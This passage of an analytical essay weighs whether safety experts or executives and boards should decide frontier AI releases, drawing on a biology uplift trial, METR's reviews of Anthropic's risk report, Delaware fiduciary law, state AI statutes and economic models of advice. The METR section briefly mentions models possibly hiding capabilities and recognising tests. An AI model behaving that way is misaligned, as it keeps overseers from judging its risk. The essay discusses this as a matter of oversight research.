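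A month after the release, a laboratory trial began testing whether AI models of that generation, including the Opus 4 series, could help novices. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

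The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. They greatly overestimated both the novices' chances and how much AI would help.

The trial was too weak to show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary. So few people succeeded that the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

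Suppose someone had put the chance of such an effect at 20 per cent beforehand, with no effect as the only alternative. A real effect would go undetected 64 per cent of the time, and a test with the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms would correctly find nothing 95 per cent of the time. After learning only that the trial had found no significant difference, this person should revise the chance to

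(0.20 × 0.64) / (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14 per cent

In the earlier example, a $500 million delay that would prevent $5 billion of harm was worth it if the probability of harm was above 9 per cent. Anthropic's precaution was probably cheaper than a delay, because the company still released the model.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

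Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the trial's result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks outside their sessions, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. A determined attacker might do better, especially with specialised software. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not.

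Anthropic could not have used these results, because they appeared nine months after its decision. For later decisions, the trial gives executives a reason to ask experts for laboratory evidence before treating models' high scores on written biology tests as proof of danger.

### Outside experts and Anthropic's reasoning

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show that experts can accept a developer's conclusion while doubting its argument. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training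 had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This disagreement matters for the next release. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great damage, the company cannot assume that a stronger model is safe too. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that even the models under review might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often than it realises.

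The review also supports the argument for first-hand knowledge. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

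METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with this access, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts cannot check METR's reading of it.

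### Why rare disasters teach so little

Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, expected to disagree with Klein about when to trust experts, but they ended up agreeing on two conditions. The situation must offer reliable cues, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. Firefighting meets both conditions, because buildings give signs before they collapse and a commander sees many fires. Long-range political forecasting does not, and in one long study experienced experts predicted events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

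Some of an AI evaluator's work meets these conditions. A tester who tries to get past a filter learns within minutes whether the attempt worked, and can make thousands of attempts. An expert judging whether a release will lead to mass deaths gets far less feedback. Suppose the expert reviews 12 releases a year for 20 years, and each carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance that none of the 240 releases ends in catastrophe is 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 79 per cent, so a colleague who approved them all without reading the evidence would probably have a clean record too. The expert also learns little from refusing a release, because nobody finds out what the unreleased model would have done.

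Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by examining their tongues, but didn't wash between patients, and so infected them and confirmed the hunches. AI safeguards could mislead people in the opposite direction, because if a filter stops every attack, executives may decide that the experts who asked for it were worrying about nothing.

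Kahneman and Klein call skill in some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and they consider it normal. An auditor may be good at checking accounts and poor at spotting fraud. Likewise, an evaluator may be very reliable at judging whether a filter holds and much less reliable at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, yet feel equally sure of both judgements. A developer could measure the first kind of skill by having its evaluators predict the results of trials and red-team exercises, then scoring their predictions. The scores would help it decide which evaluators to trust on capabilities and safeguards, but would be of little use in deciding who is right about the risk of catastrophe.

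## The case for executives and boards, and what they answer for in law

Experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe and get little feedback that would improve their estimates, so someone has to choose which of them to believe. Supporters of executive authority think executives and directors should decide even when the experts agree. They argue that a release affects many things safety experts do not study, and that the person who decides should also answer for the result. Whether executives and directors do answer for a bad release depends largely on the law, which requires less of them than this argument suggests.

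### Arguments for executive authority

A biologist can judge whether the hypothetical model's advice would help a beginner fix a failed experiment. The release decision also depends on how many customers would leave during a three-month delay, what the vetted laboratories could achieve with the model, whether the rival would use the time to sell something less safe, and whether the government wants domestic companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Most of these subjects are outside a biosecurity specialist's expertise. All of them may be outside the chief executive's too, but the chief executive has more practice weighing one department's advice against another's.

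Giving every kind of specialist a veto would not solve the problem. Suppose five specialists each hold a veto, and each blocks 10 per cent of safe models. If their errors are independent, a safe model has a 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, chance of getting past all five. This is a good argument against many vetoes, but a much weaker one against a single veto that covers only severe risks.

Executives also control the means of fixing a problem. An expert with a veto can stop the biology model but cannot assign forty engineers to strengthen its filter, pay for a larger laboratory trial or offer impatient customers a different product. A chief executive can do all three, and so can look for a safer way to release the model. The same control also lets a chief executive understaff the safety team and then complain that its reviews take too long.

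Another argument is that blame is hard to assign when many people share a decision. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that the United States should have a single president because a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The political theorist Dennis Thompson later called this "the problem of many hands". If an attacker used the biology model, the evaluators might truthfully say that they had reported their results accurately, the safety group that it had only made a recommendation, the chief executive that the group had raised no objection, and the directors that they had trusted everyone else.

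Shared responsibility can also make people less careful. A reviewer who expects to answer alone for mistakes might catch 80 per cent of dangerous flaws. If two reviewers each relax because the other is also checking, each might catch only half. Together they would then catch 75 per cent, assuming their misses are independent, which is fewer than the one reviewer working alone.

A company could give its experts a veto without blurring responsibility in this way. It could hold the experts accountable for the finding that a model is safe enough, and the chief executive for the choice to launch it. Giving one person the whole decision makes it clear whom to blame, but it does not ensure that this person faces any consequences.

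### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) raises a more basic objection to rule by experts. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that their knowledge gives them authority, meaning the moral power to require others to act. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about surgery than a patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

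In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund wrote that authority can be justified, but not by "because I know best". Expertise justifies authority only with a further principle linking the two, and Estlund holds that this principle must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. It need not be acceptable to people who are, for example, vicious. Reasonable people can doubt who the experts are, so a claim to expertise usually fails this test even if it is true.

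The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", when accurate, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to assuming the case for democracy it was meant to support. Estlund's conclusion is easier to defend where expertise is in doubt. The philosopher Fabienne Peter observes in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise does not exist. The chance that an AI model will lead to a mass-casualty attack looks like such an issue.

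*Authority and Expertise* holds that an expert's authority is justified only as a way to correct for other people's unreliability, and only if a policy of obeying the expert does not bring back much the same problem. A chief executive who cannot judge the biology may be just as unable to judge which biologist to obey. A rule that names the safety group in advance removes that choice on launch day, but someone still has to choose the group's members.

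Estlund's question is just as hard for executives to answer. The chief executive's authority over staff rests on employment contracts, and stockholders elect the directors. The people who might die in an attack did not sign those contracts or vote in those elections, so running the company gives an executive no better claim to decide for them than expertise would.

The comparison has limits, because Estlund was writing about states, which issue commands. A company that releases a model exposes people to risk but does not command them. Carmakers and chemical plant operators also expose people to risk without asking each person's consent, and they usually justify it on the grounds that they follow rules made by an elected legislature. Executives can make the same claim if the law sets suitable limits on a release and holds them responsible for exceeding them.

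### The board's power to decide

For many American companies, the relevant law is Delaware's. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for lawyers, reports that most of the 500 largest US companies have incorporated there. Anthropic and OpenAI also operate through Delaware companies. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. An opinion from the Delaware Courts quotes an earlier ruling that "ultimate responsibility" for managing a corporation falls on its board.

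In practice the board delegates most decisions to the chief executive. It could also let a safety group hold back a release, provided the directors could revoke that power. A veto the directors could never override would be harder to reconcile with section 141(a), and would be legally safer if the company wrote it into its certificate.

Courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions. Suppose the invented developer's directors approve the biology model, an attack follows and the shares collapse. A stockholder who wants the directors to pay must bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The stockholder must usually first persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue.

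The court then applies the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the launch was good for the company. The stockholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for instance, that most of the directors had a conflict of interest or that they were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the court asks only whether the decision had some rational purpose, and does not decide whether the directors should have believed the expert who put the risk at 0.05 per cent or the one who put it at 2 per cent. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this approach as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully.

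Directors seldom pay damages, even for gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that a board had been grossly negligent when it approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting. The state legislature responded the next year by letting companies shield their directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do so. Since 2022 companies have also been able to shield senior officers, though not from derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Companies cannot shield directors or officers from damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

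There is a sensible reason for this leniency. A director who owns 0.1 per cent of a company would gain $1 million from a launch that added $1 billion to its value. A director who could lose everything if a launch failed would turn down many launches that stockholders wanted. Stockholders can absorb some failures because they can spread their money across many companies.

That reasoning does not extend to people outside the company. Someone who catches an engineered disease did not choose to invest in the developer and cannot spread the risk. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, so this person cannot enforce those duties. The victim could sue the company for negligence, but would have to prove that the model made a difference to an attack that someone else carried out.

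### Protection for relying on experts

Under Section 141(e) of the same Delaware law, directors who rely on expert advice in good faith are "fully protected" (Uebler, 2020, *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*). *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that directors must also believe the advice falls within the expert's competence, and that the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Unlike Australian law, Delaware law does not require directors to make their own inquiries, but *Van Gorkom* entitles them to "good faith, not blind reliance".

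These rules suit an advisory structure and give a cautious board some reason to follow its experts. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a release and the directors relied on its report, section 141(e) would help protect them. If the group recommended a delay and the directors approved the launch anyway, they could not use its advice as a defence, though they could still rely on the business judgment rule.

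It also gives a less cautious board a reason to look for friendlier specialists. The invented developer's directors could hire the specialist whose estimate was 0.05 per cent and rely on that. To defeat the defence, a stockholder would have to show that the directors did not rely on the advice, that they chose the specialist carelessly or that they acted in bad faith. Uebler would extend the protection to directors with a personal interest in the decision, as long as they relied on the advice reasonably and in good faith.

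Section 141(e) covers directors and members of board committees but does not mention officers. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate accepts the residual risk, and that is an officer's job. A chief executive who also sits on the board has the statutory protection only for decisions made as a director.

### The duty to oversee

The business judgment rule covers decisions that a board has made, but a board that paid no attention to safety may have made none. Delaware courts have developed a separate duty for such cases, beginning in 1996 with *Caremark*, which involved a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Judge William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting important information to them. He also called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly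 the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors can breach their duty of oversight by setting up no reporting system at all, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. The court treated both as disloyalty, so a company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages for either. The stockholder has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so a mistaken judgement is not enough.

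For more than two decades, such suits seldom got past the first hearing, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved their prospects. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on the reports. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, saying that compliance and inspections did not show any effort by the board to oversee food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

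A lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and accepted management's assurances after the first crash that the plane was safe. The court ruled that these allegations were enough for the suit against the directors to proceed.

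In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. The officer had run human resources and allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers must watch for serious problems in their own part of the business and report them upwards, while a chief executive is responsible for the whole company. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded when they learned of the problem.

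A court would probably treat the safety of frontier models as mission critical for a company that sells little else. A developer's board would therefore be wise to have a safety committee, receive regular safety reports and keep minutes of its discussions of them. A head of safety who is an officer would also have a duty to report serious warnings. Evaluators below officer level would not normally have the same duty, so the law places more responsibility on executives than on most of the experts who advise them.

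Still, the duty is more about paying attention than judging well. Directors who read and discuss every warning and then approve a dangerous launch have probably met it. Because OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, a stockholder would find it harder to argue that the company has no system of oversight. The stockholder would then have to prove that the directors had consciously ignored the committee's warnings.

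Directors' liability may also depend on whether the company broke the law. Directors may take large business risks, but they may not knowingly have the company act illegally, even if it would profit. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds, whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The judge considered it important that the directors had not allowed the company to violate any law. Before AI safety laws existed, a court might have viewed a reckless model release much like SolarWinds' poor security, as a serious business failure but not an illegal act.

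### Companies with a public purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

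The law has no formula for this balance. A court will accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved. The directors of a public benefit corporation could hold back the biology model for three months, at a cost of $50 million, without having to show that the delay would eventually pay for itself. They could also launch it and explain that patients needed its help.

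Only stockholders, and not the other people the company affects, can sue to enforce the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The directors have no legal duty to the public merely because the public has an interest in the named benefit.

OpenAI has a stricter rule. Under terms it agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the directors of its public benefit corporation may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. This weakens one argument for leaving such questions to executives, because the directors are not supposed to weigh revenue against safety. But the mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, so the directors can still consider a model's benefits to users and the harm that delay might cause.

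### What AI laws require inside a company

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table compares AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

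| Requirement or penalty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework covers internal governance and the review of safeguards before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Named executive must approve a release | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
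| Maximum penalty for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

All three laws require a developer to review its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but let the company choose who makes that decision. A developer could comply by giving its safety team a veto or by letting its founder decide alone after reading a memo. New York also requires developers to disclose their major owners and name three contacts, whose only stated task is to receive inquiries. The state may still not know who approved a developer's latest model.

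Illinois regulates the company's internal arrangements most closely. Its auditors must assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for its safety rules. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has no power to delay a release. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, but no executive has to sign anything comparable. By contrast, federal law requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one.

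The protections for staff could matter more to directors than the fines do. California and Illinois require large developers to provide an anonymous channel for safety staff who believe the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. A director who has received such a report will find it hard to claim ignorance in a later oversight suit. DLA Piper (2026) notes that New York's law has no such protections.

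The state laws also make it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. This makes a release decision more like the cases in which Delaware courts hold directors responsible. If the invented developer's framework required a larger trial and the directors knowingly launched the model without one, they could not defend the launch as an ordinary business risk. A stockholder would still have to prove what the directors knew and how the breach harmed the company. Vague frameworks make directors less likely to be held liable, because it is hard to prove that a company knowingly failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

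The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring severe risks, and for checking that the whole process works. Under one arrangement that satisfies the Code, a board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and product development own them. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors the risk owners, and an internal auditor checks the process.

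The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to let employees challenge decisions about risk. It does not give the monitoring executive a veto. This arrangement is close to what supporters of executive authority want, because the people who profit from a product are also responsible for its risks, but it adds a senior colleague whose job does not depend on launching the product.

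OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to these laws, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. The document names no individual as responsible at either company. Only the separate *Preparedness Framework* specifies who can approve a launch.

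### Who bears the consequences

The penalties in the AI laws fall on developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the main ones. Legislators cut the maximum penalties sharply before the laws took their present form. California lowered its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. New York also lowered its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for first violations, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

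A $1 million fine gives such a company little reason to wait if a three-month delay would cost it $50 million. Multiple violations could bring multiple fines, though, and an investigation might damage the company's reputation or alarm its customers. OpenAI already faces an allegation that it breached the California law over Astra. The state laws also may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

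The EU can impose much larger fines, of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. These fines also fall on companies, whereas British banking rules make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a bank.

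Individual directors very rarely pay damages or legal costs themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which directors of US public companies who were not also executives had done so. Two of the best known followed the accounting frauds at Enron, where directors personally paid about $13 million, and WorldCom, where they paid about $25 million. In most other cases the company or its insurers covered the cost. The study appeared before *Marchand* made oversight suits easier to bring, but insurers still usually pay.

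The aftermath of Boeing's 737 MAX crashes shows how directors and executives answer for a disaster. The directors settled a stockholders' suit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job and left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. He later paid $1 million to settle a regulator's charge that he had misled investors about the plane's safety. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against only one person, a technical pilot who had dealt with regulators over the plane's training requirements, and a jury acquitted him.

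In a separate criminal case, Blue Bell's former president pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2023 and was fined $100,000. US food and drug law allows prosecutors to charge a responsible executive even if they can't prove the executive knew of the violation. The three state AI laws have no similar provision.

Under the release rule given earlier, these penalties change an executive's incentives very little. Suppose a chief executive owns $200 million of the developer's shares. A successful launch would raise their value by 10 per cent, or $20 million, and a catastrophe would make them worthless. If the executive cared only about this money, the launch would be worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 20/(20 + 200), or about 9 per cent, far above the public's limit of 0.1 per cent. A personal fine of $1 million after a catastrophe would lower the executive's limit by less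 than 0.05 percentage points.

Most executives would dread causing deaths, and many would fear disgrace more than a fine. Experts have these motives too, so they do not show that executives are more accountable. The legal difference is small. Executives and directors owe legal duties that most safety staff do not, and they are more likely to lose their jobs publicly, but neither group is likely to pay for more than a tiny part of the damage from a disaster.

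Larger penalties would help only up to a point. Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. A developer cannot pay out more than it is worth, and its stockholders can lose no more than they invested. A court also cannot bring back the dead or recall open weights. Accountability after the fact is therefore a reasonable safeguard against errors that a company can afford to fix, such as a faulty update or a temporary loss of service. If a release could cause a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, the board, an expert group or a government must be able to block it beforehand.

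## What is lost when experts advise and executives decide

A board that can block a dangerous release still needs someone to tell it when to do so. In an advisory structure, experts do this job, but they may want more caution than the executives they advise, and both sides know it. Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s. Their work shows how much information an adviser can pass to a decision-maker who wants something different, and when the decision-maker would do better to delegate.

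### A model of advice

Suppose the invented developer is choosing how long to delay its biology model, on a scale from 0 (no delay) to 1 (ten months). The right delay, t, depends on evidence that only the expert understands. To the executive, every value of t from 0 to 1 looks equally likely. The executive wants a delay of t, while the expert is more cautious and wants t + b, where b is 0.1, or one month. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one they want, so an error of two months is four times as bad as an error of one.

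An executive who decides without advice should pick the midpoint, five months. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.9 months. If the expert decides, the delay is always one month too long, and the executive's loss is b², or 0.01.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed advice that the decision-maker cannot check, which economists call "cheap talk". An expert who wants a longer delay than the executive does cannot credibly report exactly how long the delay should be. If the executive believed such reports, an expert who knew that four months was right would say five. The executive would learn to subtract a month, the expert would add another, and the figures would soon mean nothing. But the expert can credibly give coarse grades, because exaggerating then means moving up a whole grade, which may produce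 a longer delay than the expert wants.

With b at 0.1, the expert can use two grades. "Short delay" means t is below three months, and the executive waits 1.5 months, the middle of that range. "Long delay" means t is between three and ten months, and the executive waits 6.5 months. When t is exactly three months, the expert wants a delay of four, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. The expert prefers the shorter delay when t is below three months and the longer one when it is above, and so has no reason to lie.

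The same reasoning gives the number of grades for any b. At each boundary, the expert's preferred delay must lie halfway between the executive's two responses, which makes each grade 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest grade has width w, then N grades cover the scale when Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since w must be positive, N can be no larger than the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The executive's average loss is

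1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

For b = 0.1, this loss is about 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.8 months. Advice is much better than nothing, but the executive's loss is three times what it would be if the expert decided. Advice is also least precise when the expert is most worried, because "long delay" covers seven of the ten months.

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) compares these losses with those from delegation, including delegation where the expert decides but cannot exceed a cap. The best cap in this model is 1 − b, or nine months when b is 0.1.

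| Expert's extra caution, b | Grades of advice, N | Loss under advice | Loss if the expert decides | Loss if the expert decides up to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Once b, the expert's extra caution, reaches 0.25, the expert has only one grade left to give, so the executive learns nothing from the advice. The executive should still let the expert decide until b reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, because up to that point the expert's extra caution is smaller than the 2.9-month error the executive would typically make alone.

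*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) extended the comparison beyond this example. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information by keeping authority and losing control by delegating it. Delegation usually leads to a smaller loss unless the two sides want very different things. In that case, a colleague with intermediate views may help. If the expert wants three months more than the executive, a colleague who wants 1.5 months more than the executive could take the expert's advice and then decide. The executive's loss would be about 0.066, which is less than if the executive decided alone or let the expert decide.

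But delegation is hard to sustain. When the expert orders a five-month delay, the executive can infer that four months would be enough and will want to overrule the order. An expert who expects this will exaggerate, and the order becomes advice again. Dessein found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives up control completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a problem for a Delaware board, because the powers it can most easily grant a safety group are ones it can also take back.

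### Adding the public

So far we have judged outcomes by what the executive wants, but the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. Let t be the delay that is best for the public, and suppose the executive wants one month less and the expert one month more. Their preferred delays are two months apart, so b is 0.2.

The expert can still use two grades, but "short delay" now covers only cases in which the public's ideal delay is below one month. The executive launches half a month ahead of schedule after that grade and waits 4.5 months after the other. The public loses about 0.061 because the advice is coarse and another 0.01 because the executive prefers to launch early. The total loss of 0.071 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 months. If the expert decides, the public loses only 0.01, and the error is always one month.

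The executive's bias therefore harms the public both by shifting the decision and by giving the expert more reason to exaggerate. With an executive this lax, the public would do better with the executive in charge only if the expert were more than about 3.1 months too cautious.

These results depend on the expert and the executive wanting different things. If the safety staff own shares and, like the executive, want to launch a month too early, they can report t honestly because the executive will do what they want. The public then loses 0.01 whether the experts or the executive decides.

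### Evidence that others can check

Advice loses so much information here because the executive cannot verify what the expert says. By contrast, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a seller who can hide facts about a product but cannot falsify them. If buyers can tell when the seller is hiding something, they assume the worst about it, so the seller does best by revealing everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication assume either this kind of verifiable evidence or cheap talk.

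A cautious expert is like the seller, with delay as the product. Suppose the executive treats missing evidence as a sign that little delay is necessary. An expert whose results justify ten months will then show them. The executive can therefore infer from silence that the results justify less than ten months, so an expert with evidence for nine will show it too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale until the executive learns t exactly.

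If the executive can learn t, the earlier result reverses. The executive loses nothing by keeping the decision but still loses 0.01 by handing it over. The public should prefer whichever of the two has the smaller bias. If the executive is one month too lax and the expert two months too cautious, the public loses 0.01 under the executive and 0.04 under the expert. If the expert is only half a month too cautious, the expert should decide.

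Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know," but executives often can't verify such a claim. An evaluator who leaves out a reassuring result could say the team never ran the test, and the executive would not know whether to be suspicious. A register of planned tests would make such gaps visible. People may also withhold evidence for reasons unrelated to what it shows, as Anthropic did when it redacted findings that might have helped other developers.

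Another limit is how much a busy executive can absorb. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the seller's data, and the seller reports the most favourable items. A safety team that has run 200 tests but has room for only five in its summary would choose the five most alarming results. The chief executive can allow for this by assuming that the other 195 were no worse, but doesn't learn how much better they were.

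Some of the evidence for a release decision can be checked. A tester can show the board how to get past a filter, and a safety case can present much of the other evidence in a form that outsiders can examine. But nobody can demonstrate that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 0.5 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent. Executives therefore have a stronger claim to decide when the dispute is about whether a safeguard works than when it depends on an expert's judgement of a remote danger.

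### Effort and real authority

The model also assumes that the expert already knows t. In practice someone has to investigate, and people work less hard on questions that someone else will settle. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior finds out, she chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, provided their aims are close enough, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. She then has only formal authority, and the subordinate has real authority.

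Suppose the projects are different plans for releasing the biology model. The chief executive works out which plan is best for the company half the time. The expert's favourite plan is worth 80 per cent as much to the chief executive as that best plan, and the best plan for the company is worth half as much to the expert as the expert's favourite. If the expert's work always determined the outcome, the expert would find a good plan 80 per cent of the time. When the expert stands to gain less from the work, this rate falls in proportion.

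An expert who makes the decision succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the chief executive can overrule the expert, the expert's work matters only half the time, and the success rate falls to 40 per cent. If the company's best plan is worth 1, the chief executive averages 0.66 by keeping the decision and 0.68 by giving it up. Keeping it would average 0.74 if the expert still succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A chief executive who understood the plans 80 per cent of the time should keep the decision, because the average would be 0.83 rather than 0.80.

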